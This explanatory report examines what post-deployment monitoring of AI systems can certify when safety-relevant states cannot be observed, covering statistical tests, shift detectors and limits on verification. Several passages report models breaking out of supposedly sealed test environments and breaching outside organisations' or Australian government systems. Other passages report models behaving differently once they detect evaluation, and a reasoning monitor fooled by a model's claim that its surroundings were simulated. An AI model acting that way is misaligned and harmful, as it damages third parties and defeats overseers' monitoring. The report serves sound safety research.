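# What post-deployment monitoring of AI systems can and cannot certify when safety-relevant states are unobservable

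## Monitoring, hidden states and certificates

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analyzing data about an AI system while people use it for real work. For example, a hospital might track how often clinicians overrule a diagnostic model, a company might scan chatbot conversations for misuse, and a warehouse might log every emergency stop of its robots. Operators use the results to catch faults, detect changes in the incoming data, and decide when to repair or withdraw a system.

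Some operators also want to use monitoring results to show that a system is safe, which is harder. A monitor works from inputs, outputs, logs, sensor readings and complaints. Whether the system is safe may depend on a temperature, an undiagnosed illness or a disposition inside a model, and these may leave no trace in the data.

### What monitoring covers

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), a survey of the field by Rao, Keller and colleagues. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with developers, deployers, outside evaluators, academics and federal agencies. They define post-deployment monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement, continuous or not, made once a system is in at least partial working operation. They include the AI system and the components that interact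 with it directly, but exclude wider questions such as how fast firms adopt AI.

They sort monitoring into six kinds. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure delivers a consistent service. Human-factors monitoring covers the quality of outputs and the system's transparency to its users. Security monitoring looks for vulnerability to attack and misuse, compliance monitoring for breaches of laws and standards, and large-scale-impacts monitoring for wide downstream effects on human flourishing. These kinds are defined by subject, and they raise very different epistemic problems. A server log can establish whether a service was down on Tuesday. It is much less clear what log could establish whether a model has a propensity for scheming, which workshop participants also wanted to know under security.

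NIST gives three reasons to monitor AI systems that have already been tested before release. Pre-release tests mostly happen in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same model can also give different outputs to the same input. And some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently after release than they did in tests. NIST therefore gives monitoring three purposes: to validate that the system operates reliably in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs, and to identify unexpected consequences of using the system in a new setting. Only the first resembles certification, and "operating reliably and as expected" is still a weaker standard than a constraint that must never fail.

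Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and common terminology as "nascent", and their findings support this. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how. They asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and whether "continuous" monitoring is literally continuous. Each database of AI incidents applies its own criteria, and the term "AI incident" has no settled definition. Operators often lack ground truth, the correct answers against which to score a system's outputs. After deployment, these answers tend to arrive late, be expensive to obtain or never arrive. Operators also have little direct view of a model's components and reasoning. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty of monitoring results.

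This evidence consists of literature excerpts and near-verbatim notes from unrecorded workshops, so it is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult but a poor one to how common each difficulty is. It also includes some problems that are much harder to solve than others. A committee can write a missing standard, but a ground-truth label may be missing because no available instrument can measure what it describes.

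### Who monitors, and with what data

No single organisation has all the relevant information about a deployed AI system. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), a blog post for the Ada Lovelace Institute, distinguishes four groups that hold some of it: the hosts that make models available (cloud companies and model developers), the application providers that build products on those models, the people and organisations that use the products, and the people affected by that use. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool belongs to the last group and may not know that the tool exists.

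Post-deployment monitoring draws on three kinds of information. Integration data record who has built a model into which product and sector. Usage data, such as activity logs and flagged misuse, record what happens when the product runs. Impact and incident data record harms, near-misses and broader social effects. Stein and Dunlop judged in 2024 that incident reporting rested on voluntary programmes and that even the companies held only partial information. At the NIST workshops in April and May 2025, participants were still asking who should do the monitoring, although US federal agencies face requirements for continuous monitoring. A developer may not know how people are using its model unless a deployer tells it.

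For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists task progress, model uncertainty, system health, timing, human proximity and communication status among the relevant signals. According to the paper, a usable monitoring rule must specify the assumption being monitored, the signal and its update rate, the threshold at which the assumption counts as violated, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. Monitors can fail because of stale information, wrong thresholds, gaps in coverage or too many alerts. Engineers can in principle fix these faults, but doing so would not solve the main problem here, which is that the safety-relevant states are unobservable.

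### The heated plate

Suppose a robot heats a metal plate that must stay below 60 °C. The monitor receives only pictures from a colour camera, with no thermometer reading or record of the power going to the heater. A plate at 40 °C looks the same in these pictures as one at 80 °C.

The pictures are the observations. In this report, an observation is anything a monitor receives, from a sensor reading to an incident report. The temperature is a hidden state, which is a fact about the system or its surroundings that the monitor does not receive directly. The safety constraint is a condition that must hold throughout operation, in this case that the plate stays below 60 °C.

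The example simplifies a real experiment. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and compared controllers trained with and without infrared images. The wax tended to melt visibly as it overheated, so the colour camera provided some information about the danger. The plate in the example shows no visible sign of danger, a simplification that is useful because it isolates the problem.

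Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, give the same ideas an exact form. A system runs through a sequence of true states, which they call a path. For an aircraft coming in to land, the path includes the real positions of the vehicles on the runway. The monitor receives a trace instead, the sequence of sensor observations, which may be noisy or incomplete. A safety constraint is a set of acceptable paths. A monitor is a function from traces to a number between 0 and 1, the estimated risk of a violation:

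$$M : \text{traces} \to [0,1].$$

The constraint applies to paths, but the monitor receives only traces. If a cool plate and a hot plate produce the same trace $o$, the monitor returns $M(o)$ for both, because its verdict depends only on the trace. More computing power or a better algorithm changes the function $M$ but not its input. Randomness does not help either, because a monitor that tosses a coin before raising an alarm is equally likely to raise it in both cases.

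Background knowledge can improve the estimate without distinguishing the two plates. Suppose the plate overheats in one heating out of 50 and the pictures are the same every time. Skurka and colleagues define an ideal monitor as the one with the smallest expected error. Under their squared-error measure, that monitor reports the average risk given the trace, which here is always 2%. That figure is right on average, but it does not show whether the plate overheats in a particular heating. Skurka and colleagues note that even an ideal monitor may assess a risk wrongly because of the mismatch between the system and what the monitor observes.

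### What a certificate adds

From here on, a certificate means a justified claim that a safety constraint holds, stated with its error probability, scope and assumptions. The scope is the system, conditions and period the claim covers.

Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, study a monitor that has only images while safety depends on physical quantities such as distances and velocities. Their monitor outputs a lower bound on the safety margin, the amount by which the system is currently clear of a violation. The bound counts as valid if

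$$P(\text{reported bound} \le \text{true margin}) \ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an error probability fixed in advance. To get there, they calibrate on past episodes in which somebody did know the true state, and they assume that the new episode is exchangeable with those, roughly that it could just as well have been one of them.

The probability in that formula is an average over all episodes, safe and unsafe. If the plate that overheats in one heating out of 50 stays at or below 50 °C in all the others, a monitor that always reports "at least 10 °C of margin" is right 98% of the time. It satisfies the formula at $\varepsilon = 5\%$, even though it is wrong every time the plate overheats. The mathematics is sound, but "95% valid" does not mean that the monitor catches 95% of overheatings.

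Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, ask for more. They consider a robot controller that works on a compressed representation of the physical state, and they allow no error probability at all. In their definition a function certifies safety if its value never exceeds the true safety value in any state the system can reach:

$$\phi(E(x)) \le h(x) \quad \text{for every reachable state } x,$$

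where $E(x)$ is the compressed representation of $x$ and $h(x)$ is positive or zero exactly when $x$ is safe. Since $\phi$ has a single value for all the states that share a representation, it has to allow for the worst of them. For the plate, the certificate must assume the hottest temperature that could lie behind the picture. If the heater cannot push the plate past 55 °C, a certificate exists even though the camera is useless, and the whole weight of it rests on that fact about the heater. If the heater can reach 80 °C, the pictures alone will not support one, a result whose proof and limits come later.

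### Three ways of being unseen

Operators say that a problem was "not seen" in at least three quite different situations.

In one case, the evidence is on file but nobody has looked at it. Something very similar happened at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. In July 2026, it reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a model had reached the open internet from a supposedly sealed environment and broken into an outside organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Claude Mistook the Open Internet for a CTF* (2026). A statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) says that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had known of the misconfiguration behind the incidents until that review. By September, a scan of about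 481 million transcripts had brought the total to four, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The records had contained the evidence for months, and reading them was enough to find it. The same applies to deployment logs, although these incidents occurred in tests and not in customer use.

A failure can also be too rare to have happened yet. A thermostat fault that ends in visible flames might occur once in 100,000 heatings. The camera would record the flames, but a robot that has heated its plate 500 times has only about a 0.5% chance of having had the fault. If the fault hasn't occurred, reviewing the footage won't reveal it. Longer operation would help, as would tests that deliberately provoke the fault.

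A plate at 80 °C looks exactly like a plate at 40 °C, so the dangerous state may already have occurred hundreds of times in footage that was fully recorded and reviewed. Two hidden states are indistinguishable when every possible observation has the same probability under both, so more footage of the same kind cannot separate them. Mootz and colleagues use a version of this definition that takes the robot's control policy as given, and they note that two states may be indistinguishable only because the policy never tries the action that would separate them. For example, a drop of water would sizzle on the hotter plate and not on the cooler one, but this robot never drops water on either.

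The three situations can overlap. A plate might overheat only rarely and without any visible sign, in front of a camera whose footage nobody watches. Reviewing the footage or waiting longer won't help until someone changes what the monitor can observe. Readers of the monthly report can't tell which situations apply, because "no incidents found" appears in the report in every case.

### Three claims of rising strength

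That line supports less than readers tend to take from it. Suppose the robot has heated the plate 1,000 times.

The statement "no failure was detected" describes the record and the detector. If the camera raised no alarm in 1,000 heatings, the statement is true even if the plate reached 80 °C every time. To infer anything about the plate, we need to know how likely the camera was to detect overheating if it occurred.

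"The measured failure rate is below x" is a stronger claim and requires more evidence: a count of the occasions on which a failure could have occurred, a working method of recognising failures, and a statistical allowance for the limited sample. If a technician holds a thermometer to the plate in 200 randomly chosen heatings, the result is evidence about the true rate of overheating. If the camera is used to count failures, the measured rate is zero whatever the true rate is, and a larger sample only makes the zero look more impressive. Even if a sound estimate puts the rate below one in a thousand, the plate could still overheat tomorrow.

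A certificate that "the constraint holds" has to justify that claim for every moment of operation within the stated scope, including moments when a dangerous plate and a harmless one give the same picture. Tuning an alarm threshold on past data is not enough by itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that calibration does not turn empirical thresholds into formal guarantees, and notes that some properties depend on latent physical states or on information unavailable during execution. For the plate, the missing information is the temperature. To make the strongest claim, an operator has to get the temperature from another instrument or give a reason, independent of the pictures, why the plate cannot become too hot.

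## What monitoring of visible outcomes can establish

Monitoring works best when the operator eventually learns whether the system was right. A hospital can compare a model's reading of a scan with a later biopsy, and a company can have people re-check a sample of the prompts its filter let through. With these results, an operator can track an estimate of how often the system fails and put a statistical limit on the estimate's error. Much of what operators call monitoring doesn't measure failures and usually tracks changes in the incoming data instead.

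### Shift, degradation and violation

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a deployed system receives and the data its developers used to build or test it. These data are usually inputs, such as scans, prompts or camera pictures. Performance degradation is a rise in the system's average error above a baseline. A safety violation occurs when the system breaks a constraint that should hold throughout operation.

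Shift, degradation and violations do not imply one another, although operators often treat a shift as a sign of degradation, and degradation as a sign that violations will follow, and are sometimes right. In the example of the robot with the heated plate, repainting the workshop walls changes every picture from the camera but doesn't make the plate hotter. If the heater wears out, the robot takes longer to do its job, so its performance degrades while the plate stays safely below 60 °C. If the plate has overheated in one heating out of 50 since the first day, the robot keeps violating its constraint with no shift and no degradation, because the baseline already includes the failures.

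A model can also get worse without a shift in its inputs. If a medical guideline changes, a model that follows the old one immediately becomes less accurate on the same kind of scans. The average error of an unchanged model can rise only if the mix of inputs or the correct answers to them change. A monitor that receives only inputs cannot detect a change confined to the answers.

In the table below, "harm" covers both degradation and violation.

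| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Shift** | A hospital replaces its scanner. The new images differ from the training images, and the model misses more tumours. | A chatbot opens in a second country. Users write about new topics, and the safety filter judges their prompts as accurately as before. |
| **No shift** | A diagnostic model keeps failing on one rare kind of patient. These patients arrive exactly as often as they did in the test data. | A clinic scans the same mix of patients on the same machine, and the model's error rate stays within tolerance. |

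A shift detector correctly raises an alarm in the top left cell and correctly raises none in the bottom right. In the top right, it raises an unnecessary alarm that someone spends an afternoon investigating. The bottom left cell is the dangerous one, because even a shift detector that works perfectly raises no alarm there.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, try to measure how much of a system's operation could fall into that cell. They divide operation into states, such as a patient's diagnosis or a combination of physical activity and sensor position, and count how many examples of each state the available data contain. Blind-spot mass is the share of operation that falls in states with fewer than $\tau$ examples:

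$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\},$$

where $P(x)$ is how often state $x$ occurs in operation and $N_n(x)$ is the number of examples of it among $n$ records. For states with no examples at all ($\tau = 1$), there is a neat estimate from the 1950s called Good–Turing: divide the number of states that appear exactly once by the number of records. If 60 states appear exactly once among 1,000 records, then about 6% of future cases will belong to states that the records lack altogether.

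Good overall accuracy can hide these states. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time in the well-covered 90% of its operation and 60% of the time in the thinly covered 10%. Its overall accuracy is 94.2%, and it can stay there month after month while the model gets 40% of the thinly covered cases wrong. As Pal and colleagues point out, a shift test may correctly report "no shift" throughout.

Their main estimate is less convincing than the idea behind it. They find that about 95% of operation lies in states with fewer than five examples, both in data from wearable motion sensors and in a set of hospital records. But the hospital set contains only 275 admissions, so at most 55 diagnosis codes could have reached five examples. The result also depends on how finely one divides the states. In one of the wearable datasets, adding sensor tilt and movement intensity to the activity label raised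 the number of states from 14 to 78, and the blind-spot mass rose with it. And although a model might fail in a state with few examples, many models do well in such states.

### How a sequential test tracks the error rate

To detect degradation itself, an operator needs labels, which are the correct answers, for at least some of the cases the system has handled. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a standard label-based test, which they credit to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), and extend it. The test is sequential, meaning the operator can check it after every new batch of data for as long as the system runs.

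Monitoring of visible outcomes begins before deployment, when the operator runs the model on $n_0$ cases with known answers and gives each output a loss between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, a correct answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1, so the average loss is the error rate. The average loss estimates the baseline risk $R_0$, the model's expected loss under normal conditions.

After deployment, labelled cases arrive in batches. If $R_t$ is the model's expected loss at step $t$, the quantity to track is its average since deployment, the running risk:

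$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} R_s.$$

The operator also chooses a tolerance $\epsilon$, the largest acceptable rise in error. The null hypothesis is that the running risk never exceeds $R_0 + \epsilon$, and the alternative is that it does at least once.

Nobody knows the true risks, so the test replaces them with cautious estimates. For the baseline risk, it uses an upper bound $U_0$, which is the measured average plus a margin for sampling error. One valid margin is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta_S)/(2n_0)}$, where $\delta_S$ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. With $n_0 = 1{,}000$ calibration cases, a measured average error of 5%, and $\delta_S = 5\%$, the margin is 3.9 percentage points and $U_0$ is 8.9%.

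For the running risk the test uses a lower bound $L_t$, and here an ordinary confidence interval won't do. An ordinary interval has a fixed chance of being wrong each time somebody computes it, and a monitor computes it again and again. If each of 100 independent daily checks had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99.4%. The test therefore needs a time-uniform bound, one that holds at every step at once:

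$$P(\bar R_t \ge L_t \ \text{for all } t \ge 1) \ge 1 - \delta_T.$$

This bound has to be wider than an ordinary interval. Its width depends on the sum of the squared differences between each new estimate and the average of the earlier ones, so steadier data give a tighter bound.

The test raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon.$$

With the numbers above and a tolerance of two percentage points, the alarm sounds only when the lower bound on the running error passes 10.9%, even though the measured baseline was 5%. Increasing the calibration set to 10,000 cases would lower that threshold by shrinking the margin on the baseline from 3.9 points to 1.2.

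If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$, however long the system runs. This guarantee requires no assumption about how the data shift, but each batch of labelled cases must be a random sample of the cases the system is handling at that time. If doctors order biopsies only for the scans that worry them, the test tracks the error rate on those scans only.

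This guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. An alarm is therefore strong evidence that the average error has passed the limit, but the absence of one is weak evidence that it hasn't, because there may have been too few labels to show the rise.

A monitor can also fail to raise an alarm because it tracks a running average. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for 1,000 days and then jumps to 20%. If the tolerated level is 7%, the running average does not exceed it until the 154th day after the jump, even if the monitor records every error. Zhang and colleagues chose the running average because they want to detect persistent degradation. They also cite sequential tests that track the risk at each moment, which would be better for an operator who fears sudden failures.

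The same mathematics also gives an upper bound on the running risk, which is more useful to an operator who wants reassurance. For example, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the average error rate since deployment is below 3%. This is a claim about the failure rate, not a certificate, and the upper bound stays above zero even if no failures have been recorded.

### Making a few labels go further

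Labels are expensive because they can require an expert, such as a pathologist to read a biopsy or a lawyer to check a chatbot's legal advice. Zhang and colleagues propose an extension, prediction-powered risk monitoring, that combines a few true labels with many predicted ones.

A second model, which could be a large language model or even the monitored system itself, guesses the correct answers for the unlabelled cases. The operator computes the error rate as if those guesses were true. The guesses will be wrong in places, so the operator then measures the resulting bias on the cases where both a guess and a true label are available, and corrects for it:

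$$\text{estimate} = \underbrace{\text{error by guessed labels}}_{\text{many unlabelled cases}} + \underbrace{(\text{error by true labels} - \text{error by guessed labels})}_{\text{few labelled cases}}.$$

For example, suppose a helper model's guesses on 1,500 unlabelled scans imply an error rate of 6%. On 100 scans with biopsies, its guesses imply 5%, but the biopsies show 9%. The helper understated the error rate by four points on those scans, so the corrected estimate is 10%.

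On average, this estimate equals the true risk however good or bad the helper is, so the method needs no assumption about the helper's quality. A poor helper only makes the estimate noisy. To limit the noise, the method multiplies both terms that use guessed labels by a weight $\eta$, which it sets from past data only. The best weight depends on how closely the losses computed from guessed labels match the true losses. If the helper is useless, the best weight is zero and the method becomes the ordinary test on true labels. If there are 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one and the correlation between the two sets of losses is 0.8, the variance of the estimate falls by 60%, as if the operator had two and a half times as many labels.

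The gains in the experiments were smaller than that suggests. In each experiment, the researchers supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In the first, they added increasing amounts of noise to an image classifier's pictures, and its risk passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test that used only true labels did so at about step 800. In the second, a small language model answered questions from standard benchmarks, and the researchers mixed in harder ones from step 200. Its risk passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, after the model had spent about 220 steps, or 3,500 questions, above the limit. The labels-only test raised one at about step 530. Alarms came earlier with a stronger helper, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with the weakest helper.

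False alarms stayed below the target rate in the language-model experiment, as the theory predicts. But Zhang and colleagues set a generous target, by default a 25% chance of a false alarm over the life of the monitor. A stricter target would have delayed the alarms further.

The method needs at least one true label at every step, and the labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same traffic. The more basic requirement is that someone can obtain a true label. For the heated plate, a true label is a temperature reading. If nobody ever takes one, a helper model can still estimate temperatures from the pictures, but there will be no readings to correct its estimates against.

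### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal accuracy

Estimating accuracy from the inputs and outputs alone is impossible without further assumptions, although it would save a lot of work.

A hypothetical model diagnoses skin lesions in two hospitals. The patients' photographs have the same distribution in both, so the model's diagnoses do too. The model is right 95% of the time in the first hospital but only 70% in the second, where a new disease produces lesions that look just like a harmless rash. Any method that uses only photographs and diagnoses must give the same distribution of accuracy estimates in both hospitals. An estimate of 95% would be 25 points too high in the second hospital, and the midpoint, 82.5%, would be 12.5 points off in both.

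In general, let $a$ and $b$ be the true accuracies in two such settings and $\hat A$ the estimate. Then

$$\max\big(E|\hat A - a|,\; E|\hat A - b|\big) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}|a-b|,$$

because the distances from any number to $a$ and to $b$ add up to at least the distance between them. The gap can be as wide as the whole scale. For any collection of inputs and outputs, there is one set of correct answers under which the model is always right and another under which it is always wrong.

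Without new labels, an operator can estimate a model's error rate only by assuming something about how inputs relate to correct answers. One common assumption, called covariate shift, is that the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input does not. If a model errs on 2% of adults and 10% of children, and children go from a tenth of a hospital's patients to half, its error rate should rise from 2.8% to 6%. This estimate is reliable only if the assumption holds. It fails in the hospital with the new disease, and the hospital cannot detect the failure from the photographs.

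Other methods rely on calibration, meaning that a model is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. If the model stays calibrated after the shift, its average confidence is a fair estimate of its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues discuss two label-free monitors of this general type. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) make assumptions about the calibration of the deployed model, and Schirmer and colleagues (2025) make assumptions about the error rates of the models that supply the missing labels. Zhang and colleagues write that such assumptions are difficult to validate. Checking whether a model is still calibrated on new data, for example, requires labels for that data. In their image experiment, the Schirmer method raised no alarm in the period they considered, although the risk had passed the limit.

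### A shift detector for safety classifiers

Safety classifiers score how likely a prompt is to be harmful, and companies place them between users and a language model. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until labels arrive, which may take days or weeks. Leong therefore tested a monitor that uses only the classifier's scores.

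The monitor compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set from normal operation. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 10% of the reference scores lie above 0.5 and 45% of the recent ones do, the statistic is at least 0.35. Leong set the alarm threshold by running the monitor on 50 streams without any shift, recording the largest statistic in each and taking the 97th percentile of those values.

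He then ran 800 trials, which covered four classifiers, five types of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. In each trial the stream changed at a known point. A detection counted only if the alarm came at or after that point and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. By this standard the monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts, and with the 100-score window detection took 39.7 steps on average. Without the check against the matching stream, the detection rate would have been 91.5%.

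These are good results for such a simple monitor, but they do not show that it detects a failing classifier. Leong acknowledges that the benchmark measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of lost accuracy, because the shifted streams consisted mostly of harmful prompts and the reference set of benign ones. A classifier that works well gives harmful prompts higher scores than benign ones, so the change in prompts may have set off some of these alarms even though the classifier was working correctly.

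The opposite case, in which the classifier fails but its scores don't shift, is more worrying. Suppose users invent a slang term for a dangerous request, and the classifier scores it as low as a request for a recipe. The recent scores would still look like the reference scores, so a monitor that compares only scores would not detect the failure.

The monitor also raises alarms when nothing is wrong. On mixed production traffic, its false alarm rate rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic. It compares successive sliding windows with a threshold he set by experiment, so it lacks the sequential test's time-uniform guarantee, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows the longer it runs. For an operator who can label only a few prompts, the monitor may be most useful for deciding when to label them. After an alarm, people would label a sample of recent prompts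 to check whether accuracy has fallen. The operator would still need to label a few random prompts between alarms to catch failures that leave the scores unchanged.

### Failures that were on record but found late

Many operators do not monitor visible outcomes at all. A review of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration found that only 9% included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Hospitals may monitor a tool whose maker supplied no plan, but their monitoring tends to be manual and sporadic, and to start after something has gone wrong. Labels are also harder to get in medicine than in most fields, partly because treatment can change the outcome that would have served as the label.

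Even direct evidence of a failure is useless until somebody reads it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing its cybersecurity test runs on July 23 and needed only until the next day to identify all three break-ins. No alarm of Anthropic's had prompted the review. Anthropic was checking for incidents like the one OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic concedes that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

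Anthropic took longer to find the fourth incident, a break-in that happened in January 2026. It found the incident only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. By then it had already published the result of its July review, which missed the break-in even though the record was on file. Anthropic explained in its September follow-up that the review had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and that this search had missed a set of runs that also turned out to have internet access.

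In the search of 481 million transcripts that followed, an automated scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then read the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. That is reassuring, but it depends on the quality of both the scan and the reader, and Anthropic's tests of its monitors on the known incidents give a reason to worry about automated readers. Its new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But another new set, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident that concerned the company most, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

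OpenAI had a similar delay with Australian government websites. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that in June OpenAI's models accessed these sites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. One was a statistics service of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of the access in mid-August, while reviewing earlier activity because of the July incident at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Its review found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

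IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gives the date as September 10 and says that an investigation will also examine why the government's systems failed to detect the breach. OpenAI took about two months to find the incident in its records, and then almost another month to tell the Australian government.

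## What a record without failures shows

An operator who reads the whole record of a deployment and finds no failures can conclude that no visible failure happened during the period it covers, and can put an upper bound on how common such failures are. The operator still can't rule out future ones.

### Refuting and confirming "never"

One reading of 80 °C refutes the claim that the heated plate always stays below 60 °C. No number of lower readings confirms it, because the plate could still overheat next time. Computer scientists build this asymmetry into their definition of a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma$, and a property $P$ as a set of such sequences. $P$ is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at an identifiable point,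 after which nothing can repair the damage:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_{\le i}\,\beta \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ is any continuation. They contrast this with liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens, such as an answer to every request. A finite record can't refute a liveness property, since the answer may still come.

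Runtime verification checks running systems against such requirements. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a monitor returns "true" if every run compatible with the observations satisfies the requirement, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise. Verdicts of "true" and "false" are final. If the monitor has no information about how the system can behave, its verdict on "always below 60 °C" can only stay at "?" or change to "false", so it is still "?" after a thousand heatings that stayed below the limit.

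The monitor can return "true" for a narrower claim about a fixed period. If a thermometer recorded the plate's temperature throughout Tuesday, we know at midnight whether it stayed below 60 °C all day. In Bollig's classification, a requirement about only the next step, or any fixed number of steps, can be confirmed as well as refuted. A constraint on one flight or one surgical operation has this form. But the monitor can confirm the claim only when the period is over, and someone deciding whether to keep a system running needs a claim about the future.

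Knowledge of the system can also justify "true". Bollig describes a system that at some point produces either an error or a harmless signal, and then only normal steps. A monitor that detects the harmless signal can conclude that no error will ever occur. Similarly, if a technician permanently removes the plate's only heat source, a monitor may be able to rule out overheating from then on. Both conclusions depend on a fact about the system that past readings don't contain.

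### Reading the program instead of watching it

Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no general method can escape this limit, even with access to the system's code. He imagines a gatekeeper who must decide which programs will never perform a forbidden action. The gatekeeper may read the code and run it for any length of time, but must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

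For an unsafe program, such evidence always exists. It is the number of steps the program takes to perform the forbidden action, which anyone can check by running it that far. No equivalent works for every safe program. For any computation, we can write a program that carries it out and then performs the forbidden action if the computation finishes. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A rulebook that certified all the safe programs and no unsafe ones would therefore identify every computation that never ends, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no procedure can do that.

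One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Its safety depends on whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture has no known counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the program has a very long clean record, but nobody knows whether it is safe because the conjecture hasn't been proved.

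Pérez-Acle also works out which rules about visible behaviour such evidence can confirm. They are the rules for which a finite record of events can establish that a program complies, and for which a machine can list the records that would do so. "Publishes a signed attestation before acting" qualifies, while "never performs the forbidden action" and "eventually answers every request" do not. He advises people who write requirements to ask for something the system visibly does. This makes compliance easier to check, but a signed attestation is a proxy for safety, so somebody still has to show that systems that publish one behave safely.

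If only the first $T$ steps matter, the gatekeeper can settle the question by running the program for $T$ steps. No checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, similarly conclude that no procedure can list all the safe agents among those that combine a language model with the ability to run code. Limits on context and running time make the safety question answerable in principle, but it is still PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems.

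These theorems concern methods that must work for every program, but many individual programs are easy to certify, such as those that contain no forbidden instruction. Some gatekeepers already in use admit only programs they can prove safe, so they refuse some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs that were 24 instructions long, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length tested. Difficult cases seem rare unless someone writes them on purpose, although Pérez-Acle acknowledges that random programs are a poor guide to deployed AI agents.

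His gatekeeper has all the relevant information but no procedure that can always use it, whereas the monitor of the heated plate lacks the information itself.

### The 3/n bound

A clean record can't rule out failures, but it can limit how frequent they are. Suppose each heating fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ heatings in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

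$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 heatings without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on interpreting samples with zero events.

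Even with its failure rate bounded at 0.1%, a robot that heats its plate 100 times a day could overheat it once every ten days on average. At that rate, the next 3,000 heatings would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The operator would need three million heatings without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million.

The calculation also depends on three assumptions:

- **The trials are independent.** Suppose the 3,000 heatings took place over ten days, and a part fitted each morning determines whether all of that day's heatings fail or none do. The operator then has ten independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26%.
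- **Conditions stay the same.** After a software update or a move to a hotter workshop, the old heatings are evidence about the old system. Engineers may have good reasons to think that the results carry over, but the count doesn't supply them.
- **The record includes every failure.** The colour camera over the heated plate breaks this assumption.

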